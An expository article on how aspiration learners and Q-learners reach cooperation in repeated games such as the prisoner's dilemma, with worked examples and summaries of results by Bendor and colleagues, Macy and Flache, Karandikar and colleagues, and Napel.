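# Aspiration learning in repeated games and its comparison with Q-learning

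## Learning in a repeated game from one's own payoffs

Aspiration learning and Q-learning are two rules for choosing actions by trial and error. Under aspiration learning, a player repeats an action as long as its payoff meets the player's aspiration level, and tries something else when it doesn't. The aspiration level gradually moves toward the payoffs the player has been getting. A Q-learner instead estimates each action's value and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Researchers study both rules in repeated games, where the same players play each other repeatedly and each player's payoff depends on what the others do. Economists use such models to study how people with little information come to cooperate. Engineers use them for radio transmitters that share a channel, or for automated traders in electricity markets, where a participant may observe little beyond its own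 results.

A player can use aspiration learning or Q-learning without knowing the payoffs in advance or knowing that anyone else is playing. Such players sometimes reach an outcome that is good for all of them, though it isn't obvious that they ever should. The two rules differ in when this happens, how the players split the gains, and how easily the arrangement breaks down.

### The game and what a player sees of it

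A game consists of players, a set of actions for each, and a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's actions. The running example is a two-player prisoner's dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing its own action alone. Mutual defection is the only one in this game, since defecting yields 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto-efficient, because mutual cooperation gives both players 3. The other three outcomes are, so an efficient outcome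 need not be mutual cooperation. When only one player defects, any other outcome would give that player less than 4.

When a game is repeated, players who understand it can escape mutual defection by threatening to punish each other's defections in later rounds. The learners discussed here do not plan in this way. Crandall, Ahmed and Goodrich, in *Learning in Repeated Games with Minimal Information* (2011), consider players with minimal information, who see only their own actions and payoffs.

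Players with minimal information cannot use a large family of learning models. In "belief learning", a player watches the others' moves, forecasts their next ones and picks the best reply. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994) note in *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games* that this requires the player to know its own payoff function, form beliefs from observed moves, and solve a maximization problem. They contrast it with "stimulus learning", which works for players who lack this information.

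Their paper also explains why it matters that the same two players keep meeting. In a large population with random matching, one player's change of behaviour doesn't appreciably affect anyone else's average payoff, so nobody responds to it. With a fixed partner, my defection today lowers your payoff today, which changes what you do tomorrow and therefore my payoff, even if neither of us intends this.

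### Good enough: from Simon to the aspiration rule

The idea of a payoff target comes from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he doubted that people facing complicated choices carry out the calculations that economic theory assigned to them. He proposed a simpler rule in which people sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and take the first satisfactory option. The name for this, satisficing, came slightly later. Simon's example is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. One objection is that the seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both are satisfactory. Simon's first answer is that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

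Simon's aspiration level also changes, rising when the person finds satisfactory options easily and falling when they are hard to find. A house seller who doesn't know the probabilities of future offers, and so can't compute the best acceptance price for each day, can start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, credit Simon's article with the first formal choice procedure for an agent of limited rationality. However, the theory describes a lone searcher, since the buyers do not learn from the seller's refusals.

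In psychology, Bush and Mosteller (1953), in *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning*, described a learner by its probabilities of choosing each of two alternatives, and let each event change those probabilities by a linear formula. They applied the model to rats in a T-shaped maze, dogs in avoidance training and people choosing between two options. Later versions of the Bush–Mosteller rule add an aspiration level. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (Ezaki, Horita and colleagues, 2016) uses a version in which the player converts the gap between payoff and aspiration into a stimulus s between −1 and 1. Suppose the player had probability p of cooperating and did so. If s is positive, p rises to p + (1 − p)s; if s is negative, p falls to p + ps. Starting from p = 0.5, a stimulus of 0.4 gives 0.7 and a stimulus of −0.4 gives 0.3.

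In the limit of high sensitivity, any payoff above the aspiration makes s equal to 1, and any payoff below it makes s equal to −1. If the aspiration is between 1 and 3, the player then repeats its action after a payoff of 3 or 4 and changes it after 0 or 1. This rule is called win-stay, lose-shift, or Pavlov.

The basic aspiration rule drops the gradual probabilities and lets the target move instead. Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma (2011), in *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games*, give a full version. Write ρ for a player's aspiration level. After each round:

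- If the payoff was at least ρ, the player repeats its action.
- If the payoff fell short, the player repeats its action with probability 1 − c × (shortfall), or with probability h if that is larger, and otherwise picks one of its other actions at random. The constant c sets how strongly disappointment drives change, and h, which lies between 0 and 1, leaves some chance of staying put however bad the round was.
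- The aspiration moves toward the payoff: ρ ← ρ + β(payoff − ρ).

The player decides whether to stay or switch using the value of ρ from before the update. With a small probability δ, a tremble adds a random amount to the new aspiration. The step size β determines how quickly past payoffs lose weight in the aspiration. At β = 0.01, a payoff loses half its weight in about 69 rounds, so the aspiration averages over many rounds and one unusual payoff barely changes it. *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma* (Stimpson and Goodrich, 2003) modifies an earlier rule of this kind for artificial agents, which also don't need to know the game's payoffs or the other agents' actions.

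### Q-learning, with and without memory

The simplest Q-learner stores one number, Q(a), for each action a. When it plays a and receives a payoff, it updates that number only:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(payoff − Q(a)).

The Q-learning update has the same form as the aspiration update, with α in place of β. But a Q-learner keeps a separate average payoff for each action and compares these averages, whereas an aspiration learner keeps a single average across all its actions and compares its latest payoff with that. An aspiration learner therefore has no estimate of which alternative is better when it abandons an action.

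In its general form Q-learning has states, which are situations that the player tells apart, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much future payoffs count. After playing a in state s and arriving in state s′, the player updates

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[payoff + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available next. Setting γ = 0 and using a single state gives back the simple version. With a positive γ the numbers are on a different scale: 3 per round forever is worth 3/(1 − γ), which is 60 at γ = 0.95.

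The player usually chooses its actions by an ε-greedy rule. With probability 1 − ε it takes the action with the highest estimate, and with probability ε it picks an action at random. In the Q-learners that Crandall and colleagues tested, ε started at 0.1 and fell slowly, reaching 0.05 after the player had tried an action 10,000 times in a given state.

A repeated game is the same game every round, so a player may well treat it as having one state. Crandall and colleagues point out that such a player may be unable to reason about how its present action affects its later payoffs. With only one state, the term γ max Q(s′, a′) in the formula is the same whichever action the player has just taken. If defection today provokes defection tomorrow, the learner cannot represent the connection. A player with memory can, because it uses a record of the last round as the state. The natural record is what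 both players did, but a Q-learner that uses it needs more than minimal information, because it has to see the opponent's move.

Crandall and colleagues instead define the state as the player's own last action and last payoff. (Their algorithm also replaces the maximum in the update with an average weighted by the player's own choice probabilities.) In the running prisoner's dilemma, this loses no information. The four outcomes pay a player four different amounts, so a player gets 4 only when it defected and the other cooperated, and the table of estimates has the same rows under either definition. In one of the other games they study, though, one action pays 0 whatever the opponent does, so after playing it the learner can't tell what the opponent did.

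| Rule | What the player stores in this game | What it must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Aspiration rule | Last action, one aspiration level | Own payoff |
| Bush–Mosteller, constant aspiration | One probability, one aspiration level | Own action and payoff |
| Q-learning, no memory | 2 estimates | Own action and payoff |
| Q-learning, state is own last action and payoff | 8 estimates | Own action and payoff |
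| Q-learning, state is both players' last actions | 8 estimates | Own action and payoff, opponent's action |

"Aspiration-based Q-learning" also refers to a different idea, in which a single agent uses Q-values to pursue a target expected return instead of the highest one it can get.

### One defection, worked by hand

Take two aspiration learners who have cooperated for a long time, so that both have ρ = 3, with β = 0.01. Player 1 defects once, by accident. It earns 4 and player 2 earns 0. The aspirations become

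3 + 0.01 × (4 − 3) = 3.01 and 3 + 0.01 × (0 − 3) = 2.97.

The aspirations have hardly changed, but the behaviour might change. Player 1 is satisfied, so it will defect again. Player 2's payoff was 3 below its aspiration. With c = 0.2 and h = 0.1, values picked only for illustration, Player 2 cooperates again with probability 0.4 and switches to defection with probability 0.6.

Suppose it switches. Both players now earn 1 and both are disappointed. Each has roughly a 40% chance of going back to cooperation, so there is about a 16% chance that they do it in the same round. If only one of them goes back, it earns 0 and the trouble continues. But while both aspirations stay just under 3, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players at once, so it is the only place where they can come to rest. After the round of mutual defection the aspirations stand at about 2.99 and 2.95,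 so a payoff of 3 clears both. (A longer run of unanswered defections could have left player 1 wanting more than 3, and then mutual cooperation would itself disappoint slightly.)

Bendor and colleagues describe the same sequence for players who adjust probabilities against constant aspirations, and note that to an observer it looks like sophisticated players carrying out threats. When aspirations change over time, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) show that both players end up cooperating most of the time if updating is slow enough and trembles are rare enough.

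Now put two memoryless Q-learners in the same spot, with α = 0.2, γ = 0, Q(cooperate) = 3 and Q(defect) = 1. Player 1 defects because the ε-greedy rule told it to explore. Its payoff of 4 lifts Q(defect) to

1 + 0.2 × (4 − 1) = 1.6,

which is still well below 3, so it goes back to cooperating. Player 2's estimate for cooperation drops from 3 to 2.4, still above its estimate of 1 for defection, so player 2 goes on cooperating too. The incident closes in one round, without any retaliation.

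Over a few rounds, that is more forgiving than the aspiration learners, but Q(defect) stays at 1.6 until player 1 next defects. Five such experiments against a cooperator, however far apart, bring the estimate to about 3.02, because each defection pays 4 and goes unpunished. From then on, defection is the greedy choice. With memory and a positive γ, the calculation changes because the estimates can include the other player's response. Working out how Q-learners fare in this game requires simulation as well as theory.

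### Efficiency, fairness and stability

We can judge any pair of learning rules by whether the players reach an efficient outcome and by how they divide the gains. A "fair" division can mean at least three things.

Payoffs may be equal in every round, as under mutual cooperation, or only on average over time. Two players who take turns being the lone defector average 2 each, less than the 3 each would get by cooperating. Players may also have equal expected payoffs before play starts but unequal payoffs from then on. A game in Crandall and colleagues shows how equal expectations differ from equality over time. The players can match in two ways, one giving them 1 and 0.5 and the other 0.5 and 1, while a mismatch gives both nothing. If two identical learners are equally likely to settle on either match, each can expect 0.75 per round beforehand, but one then gets twice as much as the other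 indefinitely. If they alternate between the matches, each averages 0.75. Chasparis and colleagues call an outcome fair if players get the high payoffs equally often, which is equality over time. That standard is sensible for transmitters sharing a channel, since only one can get through at a time.

Stability is just as ambiguous. In its weakest sense, it means that the players eventually stop changing their actions. Chasparis and colleagues prove that under their rule, without trembles, this happens with probability one. This does not guarantee a good outcome, because players can settle on any combination of actions once their aspirations have adjusted to it. For example, two players can settle on defecting with aspirations of 1 or on cooperating with aspirations of 3.

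A stronger requirement is that an outcome survive trembles, which are occasional mistakes in choosing an action. A state is stochastically stable if play spends a positive share of its time there in the long run, even as the probability of a tremble goes to zero. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) shows that play can settle on an outcome that is not stochastically stable. The paper reports simulations of Bush–Mosteller learners in this same prisoner's dilemma, with a constant aspiration of 0.5, low enough that both mutual cooperation and mutual defection satisfy both players. When players started with a 90% probability of cooperating and made no mistakes, about 70% of runs ended in mutual cooperation and about 30% in mutual defection. With trembles, the simulations suggested that mutual defection was the only stochastically stable outcome.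 One mistaken defection is enough to upset cooperation, whereas one mistaken cooperation earns 0 for the player who makes it and 4 for the other, which makes both more likely to defect.

In that model the player's action trembles, in Chasparis and colleagues the aspiration trembles, and in Bendor and colleagues the player occasionally discards its whole strategy and draws a new one. A result for one kind of tremble need not hold for another.

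The remaining sense of stability concerns opponents who are not trying to cooperate. In *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, Crandall and Goodrich (2008) want a learning algorithm to be secure, meaning that antagonistic players cannot exploit it, and efficient when its partners are inclined to cooperate. The usual benchmark for security is the maximin value, the highest payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Here it is 1, which a player can guarantee by defecting. Under minimal information, a player has trouble even finding this value because it cannot see which of the opponent's actions produced which payoff. Two players who both defect forever are secure, but each gets only a third of the payoff from mutual cooperation.

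## Two players with constant aspirations

When one of two aspiration learners defects by accident, disappointment on both sides can lead them back to cooperation. Bendor and colleagues worked out when this recovery is reliable for players whose aspirations stay constant during the game. These players adjust their action probabilities as Bush–Mosteller learners do, but the theory applies to any rule that shares a few properties with the Bush–Mosteller rule. For example, the probability of a satisfying action must grow at some minimum rate, and every alternative must have a chance of being tried after a disappointment.

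A player who wanted 100 per round from the prisoner's dilemma would always be disappointed, and would presumably lower its aspiration at some point. So Bendor and colleagues admit only constant aspirations that equal the average payoffs the players end up earning by acting on them. *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1998), which presents a later version of the theory, suggests thinking of successive generations of players, each of which takes its predecessors' long-run earnings as its aspiration. Such a process could settle where aspirations equal average payoffs.

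On its own, this condition excludes very little, since players can settle on any pair of actions whose payoffs they have come to expect. Even a player who always cooperates against a defector satisfies it if the player's aspiration is 0. Bendor and colleagues therefore add trembles, in which a player starts afresh with new random probabilities. A tremble can represent a player forgetting the past, experimenting, or being replaced by a newcomer. Both players tremble in the same round with probability δ², so they eventually forget any history. For given aspirations and a given positive δ, play therefore has only one long-run pattern, wherever the players began, and only one pair of average payoffs to compare with the aspirations.

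The paper has two definitions of equilibrium, both of which let δ shrink to zero:

- In an **equilibrium with consistent aspirations** (ECA), each value of δ along the way comes with aspirations that exactly equal the average payoffs they produce at that δ. As δ goes to zero, these aspirations and the resulting patterns of play approach those of the equilibrium.
- In an **equilibrium with nearly consistent aspirations** (ENCA), the aspirations have to equal the average payoffs only in the limit.

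Suppose that trembles reduce the average payoff of two cooperators to 2.98 at one value of δ and 2.998 at a smaller one. To show that cooperation is an ENCA, we can give both players an aspiration of 3 and check that their average payoffs approach 3 as δ shrinks. An ECA requires aspirations that exactly match the average payoffs at each δ. These are harder to find because changing the aspirations also changes how the players behave. Every ECA is an ENCA. An ECA always exists if behaviour responds continuously to aspirations, but it may not be a good one.

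### From a lone defection back to cooperation

In this example, both players in the running prisoner's dilemma have an aspiration of 2.9 and follow the Bush–Mosteller rule. The stimulus is the payoff minus the aspiration, divided by the largest absolute gap possible in the game, here 2.9. Payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 therefore produce stimuli of about 0.38, 0.03, −0.66 and −1. Each player multiplies the stimulus by a learning rate ℓ = 0.5 before applying it. Both players have been cooperating with certainty when player 1 trembles, draws a 50% probability of cooperating, and defects. The table shows one possible course of events.

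| Round | Player 1, player 2 | Payoffs | Player 1's probability of cooperating | Player 2's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect, cooperate | 4, 0 | 0.50 → 0.41 | 1.00 → 0.50 |
| 2 | Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 0.41 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.66 |
| 3 | Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 0.60 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.67 |

The cycle is the same as for players with moving aspirations, except that each payoff changes the probabilities a player carries into later rounds.

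The players could easily have failed to return to cooperation. Mutual defection in round 2 was only about 30% likely. It was just as likely that player 2 would cooperate again and get another 0, which would have strengthened player 1's tendency to defect. In round 3 there was a 47% chance that only one of them would cooperate, which would again have rewarded the defector. A new tremble during the recovery can also cause another breakdown in cooperation. Even when both players cooperate, their behaviour barely changes, because the payoff of 3 is only slightly above their aspirations.

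Bendor and colleagues prove that the players get there anyway, if there are no further trembles. Call an outcome mutually favourable if it pays both players more than their aspirations. With aspirations of 2.9, mutual cooperation is the only such outcome. The proof has two steps. First, from any state whatever, there is some minimum chance that within four rounds the players reach a state in which they may well play a mutually favourable outcome. Second, once they may play it, there is a positive chance that they never stop. Suppose that the outcome has probability p now and that each repetition raises its probability from p to at least p^k, for some k below 1. The chance of an unbroken run is then at least

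p × p^k × p^(k²) × … = p^(1/(1−k)),

which is positive. An attempt can fail, but the players get infinitely many attempts with a minimum chance of success each time, so one of them succeeds with probability one.

Play may not settle on mutual cooperation when one player has a low aspiration and the other a high one. Suppose player 1 aspires to 0.5 and player 2 to 2. When player 1 defects, it earns at least 1 and is always satisfied, while player 2 earns at most 1. Eventually, either both players cooperate forever, or player 1 defects forever while player 2 switches back and forth between cooperation and defection, neither of which satisfies it. The consistency condition rules out this pair of aspirations, because player 1 earns at least 1 in either case and would come to expect more than 0.5.

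### Which outcomes can last

With aspirations slightly below 3 and very rare trembles, the players cooperate nearly all the time and average nearly 3, which matches their aspirations. Mutual cooperation is therefore an ECA in the prisoner's dilemma, although it is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. Bendor and colleagues point out that a single learner of this kind in an unchanging environment always ends up with the highest payoff available, so the learning rule is not too crude to discover that defection gives a higher payoff. A cooperator fails to learn this in the repeated game because its partner's reaction takes the gain away.

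The same argument works in any symmetric game in which both players use the same rule and have the same trembles. A pair of actions is an ECA if it is Pareto-efficient, gives both players the same payoff, and is better for both than some other feasible outcome. Bendor and colleagues apply this to two identical firms that each choose how much to produce. The firms can end up restricting output as a cartel would, without any agreement.

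A similar result holds for games that are not symmetric, with the weaker notion, ENCA. Any efficient pair of actions can last if it gives each player more than that player's maximin value. In the running example, this covers mutual cooperation but not one player always defecting against a cooperator. That outcome is also efficient, but the cooperator gets 0 when it could guarantee itself 1.

Many inefficient outcomes are impossible. Suppose two players divide their time equally between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, or take turns being the lone defector. Either way, each averages 2. If both aspire to 2, only mutual cooperation satisfies them both, so they end up always cooperating and earning 3, which makes an aspiration of 2 inconsistent. Bendor and colleagues show more generally that average payoffs cannot last if some pair of actions would pay both players more, unless a player's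 average equals one of that player's payoffs in the table. This leaves far fewer possibilities than standard theory, in which sophisticated players can sustain almost any division of payoffs by threatening punishment.

The exception matters because it covers mutual defection. When both players have an aspiration of 1, one mistaken defection can end cooperation, as in the simulations that Izquierdo and colleagues ran with an aspiration of 0.5, but one mistaken cooperation does the partner no harm and changes nothing. The players escape mutual defection only if both tremble at about the same time. If δ is one in a thousand, they leave cooperation after roughly a thousand rounds and defection after roughly a million. As δ shrinks, they spend almost all their time defecting and earning 1, which matches their aspiration, so mutual defection is an ENCA.

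A pair with low aspirations can be stuck with a third of what another pair gets in the same game. Trembles do not help, because in this model they change a player's behaviour but never its aspiration. If both aspirations were slightly higher, say 1.01, mutual defection would disappoint both players and they could settle only on mutual cooperation.

Unequal outcomes are harder to rule out. If the players alternated between mutual cooperation and rounds in which only player 1 defects, they would average 3.5 and 1.5, and no change of actions would make both better off. Bendor and colleagues show that any ENCA with unequal payoffs in this game must roughly follow this pattern, with one player averaging more than 3 and the other between 1 and 3, but they do not establish whether such an ENCA exists. Their theory therefore guarantees cooperating players equal payoffs only if both cooperate in every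 round.

Whether an inefficient equilibrium survives depends on whether one player's mistake hurts the other. If a lone defector in the running game earns 1.5 instead of 4, mutual cooperation also becomes a Nash equilibrium, and it pays both players more than mutual defection does. Mutual defection remains an ENCA, however, because a player who cooperates by mistake still does its partner no harm. If the lone defector earns only 0.5, the mistake brings the partner's payoff below its aspiration of 1, so the partner starts trying cooperation too. A single tremble can then lead both players away from mutual defection. In this case mutual cooperation, the efficient outcome, is the only ENCA.

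The 1998 version makes this the general rule. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray use a simpler test of stability, in which they slightly disturb one player's probabilities once and check whether the old pattern of play eventually returns. Broadly, a fixed pair of actions passes if it is efficient or is what they call a protected Nash equilibrium, where each player would strictly lose by deviating and neither player's deviation can hurt the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are the only fixed pairs that pass.

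In the version published in 2001, *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, the game is repeated many times in each long round. Aspirations stay constant within a round and then change according to the difference between the average payoff and the aspiration. The players also have some inertia, so they tend to stick with what they have just been doing.

### Why the partner has to be the same

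All of this depends on meeting the same partner again. Suppose instead that a thousand cooperators are paired at random in every round and one of them starts defecting. The defector earns 4 every round. Each of the others meets it about once in a thousand rounds, so their average payoff falls by about 0.003. A victim may be dissatisfied enough to defect in the next round, but this will almost certainly hurt a third player rather than the original defector. In evolutionary models, where strategies spread when they earn more than the average, defection then takes over.

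A larger group that stays together has a milder version of the same problem. Bendor and colleagues note that one defection then affects each of the others less, so they react less. Cooperation is also harder to restore, since everyone has to return to it at about the same time. If each disappointed player resumes cooperating with probability 0.4, two players do so together 16% of the time, and ten players about once in ten thousand attempts. In the limit of infinitely many players, only Nash equilibria can last.

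Long memories weaken cooperation too, even between two players. In fictitious play, a form of belief learning, a player chooses the best reply to the whole record of its opponent's past moves. After a thousand rounds of cooperation, one defection hardly changes that record, so the opponent barely reacts. Bendor and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to small numbers of players whose current experience strongly affects what they do next.

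### How long cooperation takes to arrive

A proof about the long run holds even if recovery takes a million rounds. In *Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2002), the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache looked at what happens along the way. They simulated pairs of Bush–Mosteller learners in the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. In Chicken, cooperating alone is better than mutual defection, and in Stag Hunt, nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator. Izquierdo and colleagues later replicated the simulations and explained much of what happens in them.

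One of the main cases is the running prisoner's dilemma with an aspiration of 2. The four payoffs then give stimuli of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. If both players cooperate with probability p, the expected change in p over one round is

ℓ(1 − p)[½(1 − p)² − (3/2)p²].

This is zero when p = 1 and when p is about 0.37. Below 0.37, the players often defect together, and disappointment pushes them towards cooperation. Above 0.37, one player more often defects alone, which pushes p down. On average, then, the players drift towards cooperating a little over a third of the time, which is a poor result for both.

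The players escape by luck, because a chance sequence of rounds in which both do the same thing can carry them into stable cooperation. *Learning and Framing in Social Exchange* (Flache and Macy, 2006) describes this process, which Macy had earlier named "stochastic collusion". The number of rounds needed depends on the learning rate ℓ. At ℓ = 0.5, each round of mutual cooperation closes a quarter of the gap between p and 1, so seven in a row raise p from 0.37 to above 0.9 for both players. At ℓ = 1/16, this takes 59 in a row.

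Izquierdo and colleagues ran each case 1,000 times, starting from p = 0.5. With the faster learning rate, nearly all pairs were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. With the slower one, the pairs were still clustered around p = 0.37 after more than two million rounds. Both kinds of learner eventually cooperate with probability one, but this matters little in practice for the slow learners.

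Which aspirations allow cooperation at all follows from the payoffs. When both players have the same constant aspiration and make no mistakes, the running game has these possibilities:

| Aspiration of both players | Outcomes that satisfy both | Where play ends |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Mutual cooperation, mutual defection | Either one, depending on the start and on chance |
| Between 1 and 3 | Mutual cooperation | Mutual cooperation |
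| Between 3 and 4 | None | The players never settle |

Macy and Flache found that cooperation was viable only within a narrow range of aspirations. Below it, mutual defection attracted the players more strongly than cooperation did, and above it they were dissatisfied even with mutual cooperation. In a simulation of limited length, players are also less likely to settle into cooperation in the upper part of the range than the table suggests. For two players who each cooperate with probability 0.9, with ℓ = 0.5 and an aspiration of 2, Izquierdo and colleagues put the chance that both always cooperate from then on at about 44%. The same calculation for an aspiration of 2.9 gives roughly 1 in 150,000, because a payoff of 3 reinforces cooperation so weakly that one of the players is almost certain to defect at some point.

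The optimistic results depend on aspirations that are not consistent in the sense of Bendor and colleagues, because the learners who cooperate readily at an aspiration of 2 are earning 3. If they came to expect what they earn, their aspirations would move towards 3, where a payoff of 3 barely reinforces cooperation and a payoff of 0 is most disappointing. After a long spell of mutual defection, their aspirations would instead fall towards 1, and the disappointment that should drive them out of defection would fade.

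When Macy and Flache let aspirations adapt to experience, they found both problems, a result they judged to be the worst of both worlds. The aspirations did not move into the range that supports cooperation. Flache and Macy were less pessimistic in later work, where they compared learning with a theory in which frequent violations of a norm permanently ruin a relationship. They concluded that learners can still recover cooperation even when their aspirations follow recent experience.

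These results are consistent with the proofs. The 1994 conditions cover Bush–Mosteller learners, and for constant aspirations between 1 and 3 the simulations and the theorem agree on where play finally ends. Bendor and colleagues keep the speed of learning fixed and let trembles become ever rarer, so players always have enough time to recover before the next mistake. Izquierdo and colleagues instead kept the rate of mistakes fixed, with each player choosing the wrong action once in a thousand rounds on average, at an aspiration of 2. The players soon returned to cooperation after each breakdown at ℓ = 0.5, but usually took a long time at ℓ = 0.25.

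That a cooperative equilibrium exists is therefore weak evidence that a particular pair of learners will spend much time in it. To do so, they have to learn quickly relative to how often they make mistakes, and their aspirations have to be high enough that mutual defection disappoints them but low enough that mutual cooperation clearly satisfies them. Macy and Flache's failure with adapting aspirations is harder to generalize, since their learners had no inertia. Izquierdo and colleagues point out that the later theoretical work, including Karandikar and colleagues' work on aspirations that change during play, assumes inertia and so does not apply to those learners.

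## Two players whose aspirations follow their payoffs

Aspirations that followed recent payoffs ruined cooperation for Macy and Flache's learners, but they need not do so if the players have some inertia. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues proved in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (1998) that two such players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma end up cooperating most of the time if their aspirations move slowly and trembles are rare.

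Each player has two actions and follows the basic aspiration rule. Napel (2002), in *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*, applies the same rule to bargaining and states its requirements. A player must have some chance of repeating even its most disappointing action. The chance of repeating must start to fall as soon as the payoff drops below the aspiration, and must keep falling without sudden jumps as the shortfall grows. Trembles affect only the aspiration, and they can be small. Napel suggests that a player's aspiration might jump because of good news from another game or because of the weather.

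Without trembles, such players can settle on any pair of actions, each with an aspiration equal to their own payoff from that pair. Napel calls such a resting point a convention. Besides mutual cooperation and mutual defection, the prisoner's dilemma in our running example has two conventions in which one player defects with an aspiration of 4 while the other cooperates with an aspiration of 0.

With trembles, each combination of β and δ again gives a single long-run pattern of play, wherever the players began. The theorem then takes two limits in a fixed order. First δ goes to zero while β stays constant. The players then have as long as they need to settle down after one tremble before the next arrives, so they spend almost all their time at or near conventions. Then β goes to zero as well, and the share of time spent on mutual cooperation approaches one. (The published proof later needed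 a correction.)

### Why one tremble can end mutual defection

Suppose both players are defecting with aspirations of 1, and a tremble raises player 1's aspiration to 1.2. With c = 0.2 as before, the shortfall of 0.2 gives player 1 a 4% chance of trying cooperation in the next round. Its aspiration also falls back towards 1, so player 1 may be content again before it tries cooperating. The chance of this is 67% at β = 0.1 but under 2% at β = 0.01, because the smaller β keeps the aspiration above 1 for longer.

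When player 1 tries cooperation, it earns 0 and player 2 earns 4. Player 1 goes back to defecting after about four rounds on average. In each of those rounds, player 2's aspiration rises by about 0.03 (at β = 0.01), so the payoff of 1 from mutual defection is now below both players' aspirations. Either of them may try cooperation next, which raises the other's aspiration again. At some point they both try it in the same round, earn 3 each, and keep cooperating.

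Meanwhile, the aspirations tend to climb. As long as both are close to 1, a spell of mutual defection lowers their sum by about 5β on average before a player tries cooperation, and the one-sided spell that follows raises it by nearly 10β.

A similar tremble does much less harm to mutual cooperation. If player 1's aspiration jumps from 3 to 3.2, player 1 will probably defect at some point, player 2 will be disappointed and defect too, and they will go through the cycle of defection and recovery. Player 1 averages less than 3 over this cycle, so its aspiration soon drops below 3. The next round of mutual cooperation then satisfies both players. They could end up at mutual defection only if both aspirations fell to 1, and a single round of mutual cooperation before then would stop the fall.

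The table gives the chances of two events that are bad for cooperation, for different values of β. Both become rare when updating is slow.

| β | A player whose aspiration jumps from 1 to 1.2 gets used to mutual defection again without trying cooperation | Two players with aspirations of 3 start defecting together and never stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 2% | Practically 0 |

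Slow learners find a better outcome because they stay dissatisfied with a bad one for longer than fast learners, who get used to it before they have looked for an alternative.

A pair in which only one player defects is also unstable. The cooperator's aspiration has fallen to 0, but after a small upward tremble in that aspiration it will try defection, which gives it a payoff of 1. The other player has come to expect 4, so its new payoff of 1 is far below its aspiration.

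With constant aspirations of 1, the players needed two trembles at about the same time to leave mutual defection. When aspirations follow payoffs, one tremble can be enough, because one player's attempt at cooperation raises the other's aspiration. If δ is one in a thousand and updating is slow, the players can escape after thousands of rounds instead of about a million.

### When the players disagree about the best outcome

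In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only convention that is both efficient and equal. Napel's bargaining game has two efficient divisions, and each player prefers a different one. Player 1 can offer an equal split, which pays 2 to each player and which player 2 is assumed to accept. Player 1 can instead make a low offer, which pays 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2 if player 2 accepts, and nothing to either otherwise.

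Under the same two limits, Napel proves that the players spend almost no time on refused offers, so play is almost always efficient, but how they divide their time between the two splits depends on the trembles. If aspirations can jump far from the equal split but only a little from the unequal one, the players spend nearly all their time at the unequal split. If the jump sizes are swapped, they spend nearly all their time at the equal split. If trembles can move aspirations to any level, the players spend a share of their time at each split.

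Napel's simulations suggest that play can be efficient without extreme parameters. With β = 0.2 and each player's aspiration trembling about once in 20 rounds, only 1.5% of rounds ended in a refused offer. About 62% ended in the equal split and 37% in the unequal one, and the players typically stayed with one split for a long stretch before moving to the other.

Napel also studied players who differ from each other. A player earned more if it updated its aspiration more slowly. This is because when the two players want incompatible things, low offers get refused, both aspirations fall, and the player whose aspiration falls faster gives in. A player more inclined to repeat a disappointing action also did better for the same reason, but when both players were like this, they had more refusals and a lower joint payoff.

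More surprisingly, frequent and large trembles also helped the player who had them. A player who suddenly wants more than its usual share may start a conflict and win it. If it suddenly wants less, its behaviour usually doesn't change, so the partner cannot take advantage. Napel notes that this raises a difficulty for the theorems, which use a limit where trembles are very rare. If trembling helps a player, it isn't obvious why it should happen so rarely.

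### Averaging the whole past

In *Learning aspiration in repeated games*, Cho and Matsui (2005) set the aspiration to the simple average of all past payoffs. A player keeps its action if the current payoff exceeds this average, and otherwise switches with positive probability. After n rounds, the weight β on the newest payoff is 1/n, which falls to 0.01 after 100 rounds and 0.0001 after 10,000. The model therefore doesn't need a separate assumption that updating is slow.

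Cho and Matsui analyse such players in all symmetric two-by-two games by stochastic approximation, a method for random processes whose steps keep getting smaller. Late in the game, the aspirations barely move over hundreds of rounds. We can therefore treat them as constant for a while and work out how often the players use each pair of actions. These frequencies give each player an average payoff, and the aspirations drift towards it while the luck of individual rounds mostly cancels out. Each player's aspiration approximately follows

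dρ/dt = (average payoff at the current aspirations) − ρ,

where t grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds. The players' long-run behaviour then depends on where this drift takes the aspirations.

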